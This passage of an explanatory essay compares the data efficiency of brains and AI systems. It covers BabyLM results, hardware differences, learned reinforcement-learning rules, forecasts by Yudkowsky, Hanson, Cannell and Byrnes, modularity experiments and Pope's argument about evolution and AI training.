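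Adding pictures has done little to improve BabyLM models so far. No entry beat the organisers' models in the 2024 track for text with images, and the only entry in 2025 also scored below them. Charpentier and colleagues think the track's design may be part of the reason, since entrants received images that were already processed. A model in a separate paper at the same workshop did beat the organisers' models by adjusting, word by word, how much it relied on the image.

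Children also get answers when they speak. In 2025 the organisers let small models write text and receive feedback from a larger one. The winning model wrote story endings, and the larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The winner averaged 37.6, barely above the organisers' own model in that track (37.3) and well below the best text-only models. The feedback also came from a model that had been trained on far more text than any child reads. These experiments show that engineers do not yet know how to use images and conversation efficiently, but they leave open how much children gain from them.

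### What evolution supplied

Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that children could not work out the grammar of their language from what they hear unless innate constraints ruled out most of the alternatives. Some researchers think language models have refuted this, because the models learn grammar without built-in rules of language. Bazin and colleagues reply that models do so only with more text than any human encounters, and fail on the harder constructions when trained on as much language as a child gets. They add that this does not prove Chomsky right, since a better general learner might still succeed with that amount. If Chomsky is right, though, children could learn grammar quickly with a fairly ordinary learning algorithm.

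Machines also have a form of inheritance, because each new model starts with network designs that engineers have spent decades testing and selecting. Training can also play the role of evolution. Once trained, a large language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without changing any of its connections. Charpentier and colleagues found that this ability does not emerge reliably from training on 100 million words, and they cite work suggesting that the circuits behind it form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If training is treated as the counterpart of evolution, the fair comparison is between a child and a fully trained model learning something new.

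The analogy is loose because the two inheritances differ so much in size. A trillion words at 10 bits each hold over 1,600 times as much information as the human genome can. People cannot have inherited that many facts and phrases through evolution, but they could have inherited good starting assumptions, which take up far less space and can greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

### Advantages that come from hardware

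Most of the clear differences between machines and brains come from what each is made of.

| | Human brain | Machines | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 10 watts | About 300 watts for a 2021 processor with similar throughput | Synapses store and compute in the same place |
| Speed | Up to about 1,000 steps a second | About a billion cycles a second | Electronics are faster than cells |
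| Memory | About 100 trillion synapses | As much as the owner can buy | No limit from skull, birth or food supply |
| Copying | Only by teaching | Exact copies of everything learned | Connection strengths are stored as numbers |
| Size | A little over 1 litre | Up to whole buildings | External power and cooling |

The brain uses less power than engineered systems mostly because it doesn't have to move its stored connection strengths around. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a graphics processor of 2021 could perform about as many operations a second as a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the brain's connections. Cannell estimates that reading every connection strength once from memory 3 centimetres away takes almost 3 kilojoules, so doing it 100 times a second takes almost 300 kilowatts. The brain sends only the neurons' signals over such distances, and there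 is about one signal for every 10,000 connections.

Running many copies of the network at once reduces the power needed for each. The 1,000 processors could run 1,000 copies, and one reading of the memory could serve them all. Each copy would then use 600 watts, half for memory and half for its processor, which is about 60 times what a brain uses. A company could buy that much power cheaply, though an animal living on roots and berries could not eat enough to supply it.

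Copies of a network can also learn together. If 1,000 copies each train on different text for a day and then pool the changes to their connections, the network gets 1,000 days of experience in one day. Its data efficiency is no better, because it still needs just as many words. AlphaGo Zero similarly made up for needing millions of games by playing about 19 a second. Needing so much data also matters less when many people use the result, since a trillion words of training comes to 1,000 words for each of a billion users.

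None of these advantages requires a better learning algorithm, and all of them easily pass Bostrom and Sandberg's test, because living tissue cannot copy its synapses or run a billion steps a second. Backpropagation is the most likely advantage in the algorithm itself, but the work on predictive coding suggests that local rules may match or even outperform it.

Total computation is another way to compare brains with engineered systems. A brain performing 10^14 operations a second for 30 years carries out about 10^23. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a language model that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. The new model used about 1.6 × 10^23 operations, which is around half of GPT-3's total and close to the brain's. It is hard to call either the brain or the model the better learner, because they learned very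 different things. But a fiftyfold reduction from a leading model suggests that engineers' methods are still far from any limit.

### Learning rules found by machines

Computer search can improve some of those methods. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for better rules for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. People had designed the earlier rules by hand over several decades. Most of those rules train a program to predict future reward and then to prefer the actions predicted to bring more of it.

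Oh and colleagues specified less of the rule themselves. Each program in their experiment chose actions and also produced some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. A second network, which served as the learning rule, took the program's actions, predictions and rewards as input and produced targets for its choices and predictions to move towards. After the program had made several updates, the researchers calculated how small changes to the rule would have affected its later reward, and adjusted the rule to increase that reward. They did this with many programs playing many games at once.

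The rule discovered by training on 57 Atari games beat every existing rule on those games, including the one used by MuZero, one of DeepMind's strongest earlier systems. It also did well on games not used in the search, and a version developed on a wider range of games did even better on new games. Finding the rule took about 600 million steps of play per game, which the team compares to only three ordinary experiments on the full set.

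This method calculates how each part of the rule should change, which makes it a more efficient way to search than natural selection ever had. If a short automated search can beat decades of expert work, then human-designed rules were well short of the best possible. Today's machines may need so much data simply because they are immature, so their data needs don't show that the cortex is near a limit.

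The experiment compared the new rule only with human designs, so it does not measure how well the cortex learns. The programs also still used backpropagation to move towards their targets, and the search did not have to find a rule that works with an animal's local signals, energy supply and lifespan. At 60 frames a second, even 600 million single frames of one game would take almost four months to watch, much longer than a young mouse has to learn to avoid owls.

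## What the path from specialised to general brains suggests for AI design

Computer search can already improve some learning rules, but engineers still have to decide what kind of system to build around them. Several writers have drawn different lessons from the evolution of brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected designers to start with a crude general mind, and Robin Hanson expected them to collect tools. Jacob Cannell expects AI to become more like the brain, while Steven Byrnes thinks the cortex uses an undiscovered algorithm that will overtake present methods. Deep learning now has a long enough record to test much of what they predicted.

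### General first, specialised later

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, argued that evolution could reach general intelligence only indirectly. Selection has no foresight, so a complex function can evolve only if the parts it needs are already useful for something else. Our ancestors therefore evolved increasingly complex brains without general intelligence, until those brains happened to have accumulated enough parts for it.

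His example is an eye that needs five parts, each depending on a different gene. If each gene is present in 20 per cent of animals, independently of the others, only one animal in 3,125 has a complete eye (0.2^5). A gene that helps only in a complete eye therefore almost never helps, but if the other four genes are already universal, it helps every animal that carries it.

A human designer can plan all five parts together. Yudkowsky therefore expected AI to begin as a set of primitive subsystems that already worked together as a general mind, and then to grow more complex. The evidence that brains went from specialised to general is weak, but this forecast depends mainly on the designer's foresight.

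Language models have followed roughly the path he expected. Developers first train a model to predict a very broad range of text, then specialise it for conversation or programming. In 2020 GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums, though often badly. Its successors do all three well. But in the field as a whole, specialised neural networks that classified images or played Go came before general models, and they gave researchers a reason to develop the methods and processors that general models later needed.

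Yudkowsky was less successful at predicting what such a mind would contain. He thought intelligence required many specialised subsystems, as a body requires a heart, and he called the search for one simple underlying process "physics envy". He accepted that, given enough computing power, a neural network could learn to solve any problem with a smooth enough path to the solution, but he did not think this made it generally intelligent. One basic training method, with far more computing power, has produced models that write, program and prove theorems.

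He could reply that "primitive" never meant simple, and that a modern model has many carefully designed parts. But the model learned its circuits for grammar and algebra without engineers designing them. He also thought early researchers had gone wrong by leaving out the senses, though he admitted that their failure alone did not prove it. Yet GPT-3 also left out the senses and learned from text alone.

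### A large stock of tools

Hanson, the economist behind the lock-picking analogy, thinks a brain becomes general by having a very large stock of mental tools that it can connect in many ways. He compares it to a single-celled organism, which often makes many more enzymes than it needs in its current environment. This uses extra resources, but it lets the organism live in more places and provides spare enzymes for evolution to recombine. Skeletons have no spare bones that could be put to new uses, and Hanson thinks they adapt more slowly as a result.

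Hanson illustrates the value of spare parts with a circuit that has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen logic gates between them. Each gate combines two on-or-off signals into one, and a mutation can change a gate's type or wiring. He says four gates can produce any mapping from inputs to outputs, but evolution needs more than four to move easily from one mapping to another, and sixteen are enough.

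Four gates cannot produce every mapping, because there are 16^16 mappings (about 2 × 10^19) but only about 2 × 10^14 ways to wire four gates without loops. But the same kind of count supports Hanson's main point. Sixteen gates allow about 10^57 wirings, an average of more than 10^37 per mapping. A circuit can therefore often change its wiring without changing what it computes, until one more mutation gives it a useful new function. Neutral networks give a population of animals the same advantage.

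Hanson suggests that brains have a large set of tools and simple, general ways of searching for useful combinations of them. Evolution does some of the searching, individuals do some, and culture does the rest. If AI works the same way and there is no grand theory to discover, engineers will have to keep collecting better tools. Progress should then be fairly steady, except when they occasionally find a tool that matters much more than the others.

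AI agents that call tools look a lot like this. An agent is a language model that can send a request to another program, such as a search engine or a calculator, and use the result to decide what to do next. To multiply two 20-digit numbers, it can write a line of code instead of working through the digits. But the language model, which chooses and combines the tools, is a huge general learner rather than a simple search method. The other programs cannot plan anything without it, whereas losing the calculator only makes the agent worse at arithmetic.

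Hanson could answer that the learned circuits inside the language model are the large stock of tools. He may well be right, but in that case a general learning algorithm produced most of them, and engineers did not have to collect them one by one. His expectation of steady progress has held up better, at least for prediction error, which has fallen smoothly as computation has grown.

### Why modules evolve

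A module is a group of parts with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the system. Selection does not favour modularity for its own sake. Simulated networks that evolve to do one fixed task usually do not become modular, but two experiments found conditions in which modules appear.

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of logic gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, switching between two goals every 20 generations. One goal was to output 1 only when X differed from Y and Z differed from W. The other was to output 1 when at least one of those pairs differed.

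The goals require different answers for 8 of the 16 possible inputs, but both require the circuit to compare X with Y and Z with W. Under the changing goals, circuits evolved a separate module for each comparison. After a switch, a few mutations to the part that combined the results were enough to meet the new goal. Most circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular.

In 2013 Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found that modules could evolve under a fixed goal too, if selection penalised connections. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns were present on both sides. Some runs selected for accuracy alone, and others also selected for fewer connections.

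The modularity score, Q, is the share of connections that lie within modules minus the share expected by chance. For example, a network with two equal modules and 90 per cent of its connections inside them has a Q of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was 0.18 with selection for accuracy alone and 0.42 when selection also penalised connections. The networks evolved with the penalty also adapted faster to new goals.

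Brains probably evolved under both conditions. Long axons take a lot of resources to build and maintain, and many of an animal's tasks share parts, since catching prey and avoiding predators both require locating a moving object. But these simulated networks were tiny and did not learn during their lives. Salatiello cites other work in which artificial networks became more modular through training, either because they learned several tasks or because the training favoured short connections. Finding modules in an adult brain therefore doesn't show whether evolution or learning produced them.

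A suitable module can reduce how much a learner has to learn, although the no-free-lunch theorems do not support Salatiello's recommendation that engineers build modules into AI. In the eight-pixel task, a learner with no assumptions has 256 possible images to classify. One that treats the two sides separately has only 36 cases to learn, made up of 16 patterns on each side and four ways of combining the results. But it may never be able to recognise patterns that straddle the middle.

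Many large language models now use a modular design called a mixture of experts. In some layers, a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the model combines their outputs. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Cannell describes the basal ganglia as a similar router, which opens and closes links between cortical modules. With 100 modules, it would control up to 10,000 links, though Cannell is unsure whether the brain's routing is that flexible.

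Engineers adopted mixtures of experts mainly to save computation, a motive similar to the connection cost in the 2013 experiment. Training shapes the router and the experts together, and nobody assigns one expert to grammar and another to chemistry. In 2024, Mistral's researchers found no obvious division by topic among the experts in the company's Mixtral model. Such models are good evidence that modules can reduce the computation a general learner needs, but they give little support to the idea that engineers should design a separate module for each kind of problem.

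### One optimiser, many cost functions

Evolution may have given different parts of the brain different things to learn, while leaving the method of learning much the same. A cost function scores how badly a system is doing, and learning reduces the score. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, propose that different brain areas have different cost functions, that these change as the animal grows up, and that learning takes place within a layout suited to the problems the animal faces.

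If *w* is the strength of a connection and *C* is the cost function of its area, gradient descent changes *w* by

Δ*w* = −η ∂*C*/∂*w*,

where η sets the speed of learning. A visual area could use this rule to reduce its surprise at an image, and a movement area could use it to reduce errors in reaching. The two areas would learn very different things without needing different learning algorithms.

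Marblestone and his co-authors describe how an infant might learn about faces in stages. An innate signal first trains a brain area to respond to a crude pattern, such as two dots above a line. Once the area can find faces, signals connected with social rewards train it to tell expressions apart. The genome has to encode only the crude pattern and the later signals, which takes far less information than encoding a finished circuit for recognising faces. Similarly, a duckling first learns what its parent looks like and can then use that knowledge to learn other skills, such as foraging.

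The shared optimiser has to be efficient for this to work. A brain could in principle change one synapse slightly, check whether performance improved, and move on to the next. At one synapse a second, it would take about 3 million years to test 10^14 synapses once. Marblestone and colleagues therefore argue that the brain must approximate the gradient in some faster way, though they allow that some circuits may be innate or use simpler local rules.

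Their proposal gives evolution a larger role than the universal learning view usually does, but it still includes a general learner. Byrnes similarly divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. As Asterisk describes it, the learning subsystem starts with random connections, and the mostly hardwired steering subsystem sets its goals and rewards.

AI developers also change the cost function as training proceeds. They first train a language model to predict text, then to give answers that people prefer, and often to solve problems whose answers a program can check. This supports the idea that a sequence of goals can direct a general learner. But each of these goals usually applies to the whole network, whereas Marblestone and his co-authors expect the goals to differ between brain areas. The router in a mixture of experts is one partial exception, because it is often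 trained with an extra penalty for sending too many tokens to the same experts.

If the proposal is right, an engineer who copied the cortex's learning rule but not the signals that train it might get a powerful learner that learned the wrong things. But this is still a hypothesis, and nobody has a complete list of the brain's cost functions.

### How brain-like AI has to be

Cannell expects engineers to arrive at a design much like evolution's. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains are close to physical limits, any economical machine with human-level intelligence will have to be brain-like. It predicts that methods based on reverse engineering the brain will succeed, that other methods will fail, and that advanced AI will need something like a human upbringing. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* adds that the ideal learner has only a little built-in information and that its training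 data determine what it becomes, so training on images produces a visual system and training on speech produces a speech recogniser.

The record supports Cannell on the importance of data. Engineers now use the same basic network design, the transformer, for text, images and sound. *A Decade Later* (2025), a post from the company Cannell runs, says the progress of deep learning vindicates the 2015 essay. The company is not neutral, but I think it is right on this point.

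The claim that AI will be brain-like is harder to test because it is vague. An early commenter on Cannell's essay complained that whenever an AI technique is in fashion, somebody claims the brain works that way. A language model is a network of simple units that learns from data, but it differs from a brain in its learning rule, its hardware and the amount of text it needs. It also stops changing its connections once training ends. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that to update a current model, developers have to retrain it on the old material as well as the new.

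Engineers have built closer imitations of the brain, but these have not replaced ordinary models. In *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, Zhao Guangli (2026) describes work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences on models of up to 76 billion parameters, whose units communicate in pulses and imitate a neuron's changing internal state. The models are much more efficient on very long inputs, but the headline calls the approach "non-mainstream".

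A team including researchers at Graz University of Technology borrowed ideas from the hippocampus. Liu Xia (2026) reports in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法* that their model builds a map of how things are related, generates possible futures at random, and assembles plans from reusable parts. The team tested it on finding routes, locating itself in abstract spaces, and building and taking apart block structures. It uses far less energy than a large language model, but the team does not intend it to replace one.

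Both projects aim to save energy or computation, which is where a brain-like design would have the greatest advantage if Cannell is right. A battery-powered robot may need that advantage, but a company with a large data centre can often buy more electricity instead, so physical limits give it less reason to copy the brain.

### An undiscovered cortical algorithm

Byrnes agrees with Cannell that the cortex is mainly a general learner, but he thinks AI researchers have not found its algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. His evidence is the cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units that start out with more or less random connections. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do, and simulations based on these theories are still toy models.

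Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. A person can get much better at steering a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without waiting for engineers to develop a new method. Byrnes expects a future AI to be able to do the same.

He also guesses that one gaming processor could train this AI from scratch to human level, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. At 10^14 operations a second, a processor could carry out a thousandth of that in under ten months. A brain working at the same rate for 30 years would perform about 40 times as many operations. So for Byrnes to be right, the machine would have to learn with less computation than a person, or the brain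 would have to perform fewer than 10^14 useful operations a second.

The cortex shows that one brain design can support many skills, but its learning algorithm may still be hard to find, or may resemble those already used in AI. People also start with inherited signals and learn from one another, and experiments on restored sight suggest that some of their visual circuits are not random at birth.

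Byrnes guesses that once the new approach does anything impressive, it will take at most about 30 person-years of research to make it far more capable than people. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* objected that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years to develop. Another reader argued that neuroscience, an old field, has not found the brain's core algorithm, so there is little reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years. Byrnes tentatively suggests 5 to 25 years.

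Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how long an important idea can stay hidden, since nobody had solved it despite a million-dollar prize. Alpöge has since proved it with Anthropic's language models. The example still supports Byrnes's point, because the problem had been open since 1859. But the proof counts against his expectation that language models will help in the search for a new approach only as much as ordinary research tools do.

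Language models could keep improving without refuting Byrnes's main claim. He compares them to chess programs, which get stronger every year but cannot run a business. The comparison is less convincing because language models have improved at more than one thing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports little hard evidence that larger models will soon stop improving, though prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun and Ilya Sutskever are looking for other approaches.

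Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that a new approach could arrive soon even if language models reach a limit. His estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last comparable advance was *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the chance of an equally large advance is 50 per cent within nine years and 25 per cent within three. This estimate is very rough because it uses a single interval, and it can't be used to predict whether the next advance will come from the cortex.

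Alexander also expects companies to stay with language models as long as larger ones keep getting better, and to try other methods when that stops. If so, an algorithm based on the cortex could exist for some time before anyone trained it on a large scale. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could train his version, so it would not need a large company.

### Whether evolution resembles AI training

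In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) objects to using human evolution to predict how AI will develop. He was responding to the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead, as human abilities did, because training will produce an inner learner that improves much faster than the training process. Pope thinks the human leap had a cause that AI development does not share.

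Most animals lose everything they have learned when they die, and only their genes pass to the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update in that time. If people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learn through culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human abilities grew quickly because people had found a way to keep what they learned.

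AI developers never had to wait for such a change, because they can save a trained network, reuse its data and copy it exactly. They also put most of their computing power into training a few large models, whereas evolution in effect spread its computation over a vast number of short-lived learners. Pope notes that when researchers have trained an outer process to improve an inner learner, the inner learner has used far less than a billion times as much computation as the outer process. In one well-known method the ratio was between 10 and 40, and later work removed almost all of the inner learning with little loss of performance.

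Oh and colleagues found a better rule for reinforcement learning by searching for one, which shows that an outer process can still be useful. But their method was far more efficient than natural selection, so it supports Pope's point that engineers need not search the way evolution did.

Pope's argument hardly affects Yudkowsky's forecast, which already assumed that designers would work differently from evolution. It is a bigger problem for Byrnes's argument from farming and rockets, because if culture produced most of the growth in human abilities, those achievements are weaker evidence that the cortex has an exceptional learning algorithm. Byrnes can reply that people first had to be able to create and absorb a culture. For instance, deaf children who came together in Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s created a sign language with its own grammar, which no adult had taught them.

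Engineers can sometimes learn from evolution, because the cause of an evolutionary result is sometimes also present in AI development. That is Pope's own test, so he goes too far if he means that they can learn nothing from evolution. For example, networks evolved modules when selection penalised connections, and moving data around a computer uses energy, so engineers have a similar reason to keep most communication local. But the genomic bottleneck does not apply to developers, who can pass on every connection of a trained network.
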